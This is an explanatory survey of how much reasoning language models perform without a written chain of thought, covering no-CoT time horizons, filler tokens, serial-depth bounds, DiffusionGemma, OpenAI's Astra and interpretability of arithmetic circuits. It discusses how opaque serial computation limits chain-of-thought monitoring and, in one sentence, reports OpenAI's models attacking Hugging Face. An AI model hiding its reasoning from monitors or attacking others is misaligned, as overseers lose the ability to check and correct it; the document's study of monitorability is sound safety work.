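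A score of 45% depends on the mix of problems, since the same model would score lower on harder ones. The 50% time horizon is meant to avoid this problem. It measures how long, in minutes, humans take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. METR introduced the measure for software and research tasks, and Greenblatt applied it to immediate answers in mathematics.

Researchers estimate the horizon by fitting a logistic curve, which can be written as

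p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes people t minutes, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply the chance falls. If t equals h, then t/h is 1 and the chance is one half.

Suppose a model solves 80% of one-minute problems and 20% of sixteen-minute problems. The curve through these two points has h = 4 and β = 1, and predicts 67% at two minutes, 50% at four minutes and 33% at eight. With real data, a program finds the h and β that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

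Given five copies of each problem, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME qualifier three to four minutes, so its horizon was about 3.5 minutes. Qualifiers are good high-school mathematicians, and average adults would need much longer. Repeats lengthened the horizon by about 0.4 doublings, a factor of 2^0.4 or about 1.3, in models that could use them. Without repeats, Opus 4.5's horizon would therefore be about 2.7 minutes.

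These figures are less exact than they look. In January, METR (2026) noted that a two-parameter curve can't fit very easy and very hard tasks separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can appear to get worse at easy ones. In March, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons on its own tasks by up to 35%. The choice of tasks adds to the uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction.

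Another weakness of Greenblatt's horizon is that it relies on Opus 4.5's estimates of how long students would take on each problem, rather than on measured times. If the true times were all double these estimates, Opus 4.5's own horizon would be 7 minutes instead of 3.5. The other models' horizons would double too, so comparisons between models would still hold.

Errors that grow with the length of the problem would be more serious. Suppose problems that Opus 4.5 rates at one minute do take one minute, but problems it rates at four minutes really take eight. If a model's horizon rose from one rated minute to four, it would seem to have doubled twice when it had really doubled three times, and an estimate of the speed of progress based on it would be a third too low.

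Opus 4.5 might also rate a problem as quick for people because it can easily solve the problem itself, which would make its own curve look smoother than it should. The rejected AIME and AMC problems offer some reassurance, since Opus 4.5 could answer most of the hard ones immediately and still rated them as hard. Greenblatt has little trust in ratings below half a minute, so they can't give useful horizons for weak models such as GPT-3.5, which can only solve very short problems. Timing students on even a small sample of the problems would show how far off the ratings are.

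### From trained dots to three-step recall

In early experiments in 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). To find out whether transformers were incapable of using filler or just hadn't learned how, the researchers trained a very small, four-layer transformer on a task suited to filler.

In the 3SUM task, the network gets a list of items such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. It has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in each digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because their first digits add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7). One way to solve the task is to add up every pair, then look for a third item that brings the total to zero. The pairs can be added independently, so each dot can handle one pair. A list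 of four items has 6 pairs, and a list of twelve has 66.

The network learned to solve 3SUM perfectly with dots, but without them it did poorly on longer lists, even after five times as much training. It learned to use the dots only when its training included written solutions that went through the pairs independently. It didn't learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as steps usually do when people write solutions. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler such as dots.

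Large models nevertheless developed the ability without special training. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to show a measurable gain in Greenblatt's tests. Its score on the competition problems rose from 19.2% to 21.9% when he repeated them. Researchers had therefore overlooked the effect for more than a year.

Tests of recall show how many steps a model can take without writing them down, but an immediate answer to a two-step question can be misleading, because the model may skip the middle step. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without working out that the year was 1984, because her name and the country often appear together, or because the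 United States is a good guess. They removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided shortcuts by teaching models invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts.

In his 2026 study, Greenblatt used only real facts and chose questions for which guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. One three-step question asks for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro got this right immediately.

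With filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, up from 46% and 18% without it. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%. It did better than the newer Opus 4.5 on these questions but worse on the competition problems, so a model's ability without written reasoning depends on the type of problem. On four-step questions, every model did about as well as chance.

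Part of the difficulty is remembering the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of all the possible facts in the prompt and repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 completed three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time.

It also matters whether one step depends on the result of another. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reliably added the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168), and a network can recall those two facts at the same time. Greenblatt also asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead (76 + 6 = 82), but a model has to find the sum before it can look up the name. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Gemini succeeded 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

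Larger sets of similar questions showed the same pattern. With repeats, Opus 4.5 got 86% of the sums right but only 7% of the element names. With filler, Gemini got 89% of the sums and 36% of the element names right.

### Newer models

Baherwani and colleagues repeated the nested arithmetic test in 2026 with 13 models and 1,000 new problems. Opus 4.5 scored 46% without filler and 57% with it, close to Greenblatt's 47% and 59%. Opus 4.6 went from 62% to 92%, which would be by far the largest gain from filler in the study.

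That gain is doubtful. Users can't write the start of Opus 4.6's reply, and the researchers warn that this may have affected which of its answers counted. The published margins of error suggest that many were left out. For most models, the margins fit a sample of 1,000 answers, but for Opus 4.6 they fit only about 400 without filler and about 80 with it. If the two scores come from different problems, some of the 30-point difference could be due to the problems rather than the filler.

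GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the same arithmetic with no filler, and 98.5% on multiplying four-digit numbers. GPT-5.2 had scored 23% and 33% on the same two tests. GPT-5.5 doesn't allow a pre-filled reply either, so these results depend on the setting that turns reasoning off. If that setting works as intended, GPT-5.5 can do almost all of this arithmetic without writing out any steps, and evaluators will need harder problems to find its limits.

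Outsiders can't run the same test on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, because they can't turn those models' thinking off.

### Why the score is a lower bound

If a test rules out hidden reasoning, memorised answers and lucky guesses, its score is a lower bound on what the model can do without written reasoning. A better prompt may reveal more. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to add two facts without giving it examples, it got 65% right. Repeating the question five times raised this to 85%. The model had the same weights both times, so the lower score understated its ability. The 51% on competition problems may also be too low, since Greenblatt tried only some of the possible prompts.

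A leak can instead raise the score above what the model could achieve by solving the problems in its activations. This can happen if the model reasons where the evaluator can't see it, or has seen the problems before.

Even a clean test doesn't show how the model found an answer. Opus 4.5 might have reached 105 in the octopus problem by multiplying 7, 5 and 3, or it might have remembered the standard combinatorics result that eight objects can be paired off in 105 ways. Giving the octopus ten tentacles would catch a model that knew only the number 105, but a model that had memorised the sequence 1, 3, 15, 105, 945 would still answer correctly without multiplying.

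## Theory of how much a model can compute without writing

A clean test without written reasoning gives a lower bound on what a model can do in its activations. Theorists look for an upper bound on how long a computation can fit between one written token and the next. This bound depends on how the network's parts connect, so finding it requires knowledge of the model's design but not its chain of thought.

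### Steps that have to wait for each other

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. One person has to do them one after another, but a large team can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. Work that a team can divide like this is called parallel, and work in which each step needs the previous result is called serial.

Repeated squaring is serial, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. One example starts with 2 and, at each step, squares the number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. The sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, because 16² = 256 leaves 25 and 25² = 625 leaves 9. Cryptographers use the same calculation, with a divisor hundreds of digits long, to make puzzles that take a set time to solve however many computers work on them.

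A transformer can do many computations in parallel, but only a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each token. Filler tokens allow more parallel computation, while a written chain of thought allows more sequential steps.

### Transformers with and without a chain of thought

To make precise how much a transformer can compute without writing, theorists compare it with a circuit, a diagram of simple operations joined by wires. A circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarize several proofs that shallow circuits can compute anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass. As the input gets longer, the depth of these circuits either stays constant or grows like the logarithm of the input's length, depending on the assumptions. Making the input a thousand times longer adds only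 about 10 to the base-2 logarithm of its length.

Many problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time probably need far deeper circuits. One example is finding the best plan when the results of each action are partly random. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every case of such a problem in one pass.

Written steps remove the limit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a slightly modified transformer can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps can also grow polynomially with the input. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

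These results assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and that the network stores its numbers with limited precision. The claim that such a network can't solve some problems without writing also depends on the conjecture that not every polynomial-time problem has a shallow circuit, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give the longest calculation a particular model can do on a particular prompt. And a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them.

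### Counting the depth of a network

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring a particular model by counting the simple operations its network has to do in sequence. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, as does applying a function to a single number.

The worked example is a small network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four artificial neurons each, and produces one number. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the network can add them in pairs.

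| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so 9 is only an upper bound. The definition counts any function of a single number as one operation, as long as it consists of smooth pieces. The small network computes a piecewise linear function of one input, so a single operation could replace the whole network, and its true depth is 1. A language model has far too many inputs to be replaced this way, and finding its shallowest circuit is probably intractable.

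For a language model, an evaluator also marks the points where the computation passes through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between these points. A model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning therefore has the same opaque serial depth as one that processes a text of the same total length in a single pass.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest, with 1 billion weights, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. The length of the text has little effect on the bound. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8 operations.

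Calculating these bounds by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does it in seconds but overestimates them by about 28%. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model of similar active size. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. Later figures from the same program don't fit that pattern. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a larger version without experts. Either the reduction in depth depends on the details of the design, or the bounds are too loose to show it.

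### How depth grows in other designs

The differences are much larger when a network can pass activations along routes that an ordinary transformer lacks. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the list of numbers at each position. The last column gives only the number of layers or token-to-token steps on the longest path, for 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, leaving out the logarithms.

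| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 12 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1,012 |
| Latent chain of thought | L × T × (log T + log D) | 12,000 |

In a transformer, the longest path passes through the layers once. The logarithms come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. A recurrent network also passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a path can take 1,000 steps between tokens as well as 12 steps up through the layers. In a latent chain of thought, such as Coconut's, the path can pass through all 12 layers 1,000 times. Here T counts the latent steps, except inside the logarithm. If a model could store activations in a permanent memory and keep building on them, L, T and D would not limit the path's length.

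The formula for recurrent networks is an upper bound too, and some designs fall far below it. Mamba, for example, usually passes a hidden state along one token at a time. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that a mathematically equivalent calculation can be done in parallel, so Mamba's depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's.

### DiffusionGemma and what counts as interpretable

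Deciding which parts of a computation a person can interpret takes judgment, and the decision can greatly change the result. For example, an ordinary model writes one token at a time, but Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the entire block up to 48 times.

Between revisions, the model passes on a draft of the text and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it is considering. If it gives "30" a probability of 70% and "35" a probability of 30% in Carmen's problem, the blend contains both tokens, while the draft can show only one.

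If an evaluator treats everything between revisions as uninterpretable, the upper bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma 4 model with the corresponding design. If the intermediate states count as interpretable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The larger bound also assumes that DiffusionGemma makes all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

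Engels and colleagues tested whether the blends were readable by keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, so it didn't need any information hidden in the unlikely tokens. Most of the tokens above the 3% threshold were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. Many of the eight most likely tokens made no sense, apparently because the model often gave one token nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

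This is good evidence for the lower figure, at least for this model. But someone who can read every draft may still not understand how one led to the next, because later parts of the text can change earlier ones. Engels and colleagues also warn that heavy reinforcement learning or a different design could make the blends much harder to read.

### Redwood Research's definition

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research would give DiffusionGemma the higher figure, because their November 2026 definition counts an intermediate state as interpretable based on how the model came to produce it, not on whether someone has read it.

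Under these rules, a model must have learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Developers can't add new tokens that have no human meaning, or let the model pass on blends of tokens. They also can't train it to use ordinary words as a code for its activations, a rule meant to exclude systems that translate activations into English-looking text and back. Finally, they can't tune the tokens as adjustable numbers during training to suit the next step, as they do with activations.

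Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break these rules, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible. A model that writes gibberish can therefore have the same depth as one that writes clear English. Sheffield and colleagues chose this approach so that a developer can calculate a model's depth from its design before training it. As a result, the depth doesn't measure legibility or faithfulness.

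They also count operations differently. One operation can be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and the circuit can have up to 10²⁶ operations. Since Gemma 3 stores its activations as 16-bit numbers, one operation can take in four of them. With this and other savings, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of 1,954 instead of 4,490. The network is the same in both cases, so depths are comparable only if people calculate them the same way.

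For a standard transformer, the new measure is roughly

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. With 100 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of about a million tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the text adds only 100, while doubling the layers adds 8,900.

The measure can still be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, has an unusually high depth because it repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 sequential operations. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition, since the rescaling uses no learned weights and can't carry out any reasoning that would be a concern.

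### What is known about Astra

Concern about OpenAI's Astra began on September 1, 2026, when The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, or looping, which means reusing its layers. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that looping improves the performance of a model of a given size, and that some studies found looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing.

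Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the tests with filler tokens and co-wrote the Redwood definition, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

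Looping alone doesn't make a model unusually deep. A 60-layer block that runs twice has the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer network. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger ordinary model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that this design has no hidden state that accumulates over an entire answer, and that extra loops presumably stop helping at some point.

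Jakub Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which rules out the most alarming possibilities. Astra could still be much deeper than the models just before it, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4's depth was 100 units and the previous model's was 70, Astra's could be almost 200, nearly three times its predecessor's. Sheffield and colleagues consider an increase of two or three times possible. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number of operations.

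Astra's chain of thought is substantially less useful to monitors than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Greater depth could be part of the reason, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

The critics worry more about designs such as the full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues described in August 2026. It passes activations from token to token along with the ordinary text. Users could still read a chain of thought, but a second, unreadable one would run alongside it through the whole document. If one pass had a depth of 5,000 and the document had 100,000 tokens, the longest opaque path could be about 500 million operations. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on Redwood's measure.

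No public evidence shows that a leading commercial model works like this. Outsiders have only press reports that Astra loops some of its layers and a statement from OpenAI that implies a limit on how much difference the looping can make. They know less about the other leading closed models, whose depths are not public.

### Training a model to leave out its steps

Developers can also reduce written reasoning without changing the network's design. In implicit chain-of-thought training, which Deng, Choi and Shieber introduced in 2024, a model first learns from complete written solutions. Developers then remove the steps a few at a time as training continues.

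For Carmen's problem, the model would first learn to write 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The next stage's training examples would omit the first equation, and eventually the examples would contain only the answer. If the method works, the network now does the multiplications and the addition in its layers. This doesn't increase its opaque serial depth, because it has the same layers as before and has only learned to use them for steps it used to write down.

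*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this training succeeds on a task called parity. In the paper's experiment, each example is a row of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The answer is the product of the numbers in 16 secret positions, which are the same in every example. There are about 145 million ways to choose 16 positions out of 30.

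A network trained only on the answers gets almost no guidance. Even if it has found 15 of the 16 positions, its answers are no better than coin tosses, so training can't reward it for being close. Theorists had already proved that gradient-based methods (which improve a network through many small adjustments) can't learn the task from a reasonable number of examples without intermediate steps.

Written steps break the task into small pieces. The network multiplies the 16 numbers in pairs and writes down the 8 products, then multiplies those in pairs to get 4 numbers, then 2, then the answer. It can learn each multiplication separately, because finding the right two numbers to multiply immediately improves its predictions.

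Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with all 15 products visible, then replaced them with zeros one level at a time. The error jumped whenever a level was removed and soon fell back to almost zero. By the end, the network received only the 30 numbers and answered every test example correctly. Each layer had learned to compute one level and attended to exactly the pairs it had to multiply.

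The theorem covers the general case, in which the answer is the product of k of n numbers. It guarantees that, for large enough n, a network with log₂ k layers will almost certainly learn the task in log₂ k stages, using slightly more than n² examples per stage. The original method, which removes one step at a time, would need k − 1 stages, or 15 instead of 4 when k is 16.

The guarantee applies to a much simplified transformer. Training adjusts only the weights that control attention, and a fixed function does the multiplying. The researchers set in advance which layer handles which level of the calculation, restricted what each position could attend to, and rounded the attention weights to whole numbers. So the network had to learn which numbers to multiply, but much of the method was built in. Ordinary mathematics problems don't come with such a neat tree of steps, and the researchers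 acknowledge that their schedule would be hard to apply to a large language model.

Even so, a long chain of thought is weak evidence that a problem requires a long serial computation. The parity solution has 15 written steps, but the network needs only four layers to do the same work because many of the steps can be done in parallel. Huang and colleagues report that the original implicit method also worked on more practical reasoning tasks. They suggest that something similar may happen when models train on their own answers and their reasoning gets shorter.

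### From a depth limit to a model's ability

A limit on a model's depth can rule out an explanation of how it reached a correct answer. Suppose a problem asks for the remainder after squaring a number 10,000 times, with a divisor hundreds of digits long, and a model with a depth of at most 4,490 answers correctly in one pass. If each squaring requires at least one sequential operation, the model can't have done all 10,000 squarings.

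It might have found a shortcut, though. After ten squarings, the sequence that began 2, 4, 16, 25, 9 arrives at 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 30 powers. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 30, so the answer is the same as 2⁴ = 16. The same method works for a huge divisor if the solver knows its prime factors. How much serial work a problem needs can therefore depend on what the solver already knows, and a model learns many facts and patterns in training.

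In the extreme case of memorization, a table of every possible question and its answer would need very little depth, however long the original calculations were. Both definitions limit a circuit's size partly to exclude such tables. But a model can do well on a test by storing only the cases on it, or by learning a rule that covers most of them.

The limit rules out almost nothing for easy problems. Carmen's total takes two multiplications and an addition, so a network that can do thousands of operations in sequence has far more depth than it needs. The network could calculate the answer, 70, recall it or guess it without exceeding the limit.

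Growth in depth also poorly explains recent progress. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that, if current trends continue, the depth of ordinary transformers will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the 50% time horizon without written reasoning has doubled about every year since 2019, reaching roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. This gap makes it likely that much of the improvement in newer models comes from better use of the depth they have, although the two rates needn't match, because time horizons are measured in human minutes and depth in network operations.

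Two models with the same depth limit can differ greatly in how much mathematics they can do before they write anything. OpenAI found in November 2026 that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predict text better, also reason better without writing, as do models with certain architectural changes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates with better reasoning without writing.

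## Reverse-engineering arithmetic inside networks

A network's depth limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in one forward pass, but many different calculations fit within that limit. To find out which one a network performs, researchers read and alter its activations and weights, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Much of this work has been on arithmetic, because researchers can generate as many problems as they like and know the correct answer to each.

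### Four ways to look inside

The two main parts of a transformer layer are attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons, which then processes it at each position. On Carmen's problem, attention heads might bring the 3 and the 10 to the same position, and neurons might then produce the 30.

A researcher who suspects this can train a probe, a small program that predicts the 30 from the network's activations. If the probe works on problems it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the activations, but the network may never use it. A powerful probe could also multiply 3 by 10 itself, so researchers keep probes simple and often compare them with probes trained on a network with random weights.

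Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part, such as a neuron or attention head. The researcher sets the part's output to zero, or to its average over many problems, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the part mattered, though perhaps only for something general, such as recognising that the question calls for a number. If the answer stays the same, another part may have made up for the loss.

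Activation patching can also show what information the network uses. The researcher first runs the network on a version of the problem in which Carmen solves 4 crosswords, for a total of 80 minutes, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the original problem and replaces one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the answer moves from 70 towards 80, that activation carried information about the crosswords and later layers used it. Brauer and colleagues did this by moving filler activations from one question to another.

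Repeating these tests on many parts can reveal a circuit, which *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes as the subnetwork responsible for a particular ability. (Theorists use the same word for a diagram of simple operations.)

An attribution graph maps how a network got from one prompt to its answer. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so *Circuit Tracing* uses a replacement model that imitates the original using more interpretable units called features. One feature might be active whenever a sum ends in 5. The graph shows which features strengthened or weakened others. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original network.

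### Addition on a clock

The most complete explanation so far is of a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock (9 + 5 − 12 = 2).

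The network had learned to add angles. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

Inside the network, each angle is stored as a sine and a cosine. For a clock hand of length 1, the sine is how far the tip is to the right of the centre, and the cosine is how far it is above. The 9 therefore has sine −1 and cosine 0, and the 5 has sine 0.5 and cosine −0.87. To get the sine and cosine of the combined angle, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

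cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 9 and 5, the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 2 o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores cos 0° = 1, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. But 3 is only 30° away from 2 and scores 0.87, which is close to the correct answer's score.

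Adding scores from several circles solves this problem. Suppose a second clock moves its hand 150° for each hour instead of 30°. The 3 is now 150° from the 2 and scores −0.87. Over both clocks, the 2 scores 2, the 3 scores 0, and no other hour scores more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in detail used five circles with different spacings, which they call its key frequencies.

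They tested this explanation on 433 of the 512 neurons by replacing each neuron's activation with a formula that used the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Accuracy didn't change, and the loss, which measures how little probability the network gives to correct answers, rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the output made performance much worse. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the network had been making the answers slightly worse.

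### Progress that test scores missed

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but failed on the others, as a network that had memorised its training data would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to define two measures of what was happening in the network before the jump. One of them, restricted loss, is the network's loss when its output keeps only the key frequencies. It falls as the circular method improves, even if other parts of the network still make the final answer wrong.

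Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies from the network's output. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones does little harm. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, and rises as it starts using the circles.

| Passes through the training data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | What the network is doing |
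|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Memorising the training pairs |
| 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high | Building the circular method |
| 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | Discarding memorised answers |

The network was learning the general method for about 8,000 passes while its test loss hardly moved. Test performance jumped when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Someone who saw only the test scores would have thought the network was learning nothing until the ability suddenly appeared.

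However, Nanda and colleagues could calculate these measures only after they had reverse-engineered the finished network and found its five frequencies, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come. They also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures apply only to small networks on this task. A sudden jump in a benchmark score might have a similar explanation, but nobody can calculate restricted loss for a network solving competition mathematics problems.

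### Similar networks can learn different algorithms

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks much like the one in the clock study often learn another method, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 7. The numbers 12 and 2 also add up to 2, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. Each of the other sums has its own line, and together the lines divide the circle like cuts through a pizza. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

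The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The network then has to rely on circles with other spacings.

Changing a network's width or attention strength can abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza method at once. Both methods can give the same answers, so even testing every possible pair of inputs might not reveal which one a network uses.

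### Addition by trigonometry in language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, along with many other things, so they might add differently from networks trained only on arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

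The models represent each number by its position on four circles and its distance along a line, a shape that the researchers call a helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Carmen's 30 minutes and 40 minutes are both at the start of the 10-circle, so their total ends in 0. On the 100-circle they are at 108° and 144°, which add up to 252°, the position of 70. The number 170 has the same position on that circle, and the line helps tell the two apart.

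To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in an approximation based on nine numbers instead of the full 4,096-number activation. At the best layer, this had 86% of the effect of patching in the real activation. The figure was 95% for subtracting 23 but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

GPT-J has 28 layers. For a sum such as 30 + 40, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19–27 translate that helix into the answer. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm, after the method in the one-layer network.

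They suspect that the neurons in layers 14–18 combine the two helices using trigonometric identities like those Nanda and colleagues found, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. Their description of the neurons is also incomplete. GPT-J could still complete 80% of prompts when only 1% of its neurons worked normally and the rest were fixed at their averages. When formulas based on the helix replaced that 1%, performance was about three-quarters as good, which suggests that the formulas account for roughly 60% of the sums.

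### Addition by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They argued that the models use a "bag of heuristics", partial rules that each apply to some problems and make certain answers more likely.

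One example is 226 − 68 = 158. A neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule identifies 158, but 158 gets the highest total score because it satisfies more of the rules, or satisfies them more strongly, than other numbers do.

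The researchers first used patching to find the circuit for arithmetic. When they replaced Llama3-8B's activations outside the circuit with averages, the correct answer still received 96% of its normal score on their scale. This shows that they had found the right parts of the network, but not how those parts work.

They then examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule the researchers had defined, such as "the result is in a certain range". A neuron matched a rule if there was enough overlap between the problems that activated it most and the problems the rule covered.

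Ablation showed that these rules mattered. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because other rules also supported them. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply.

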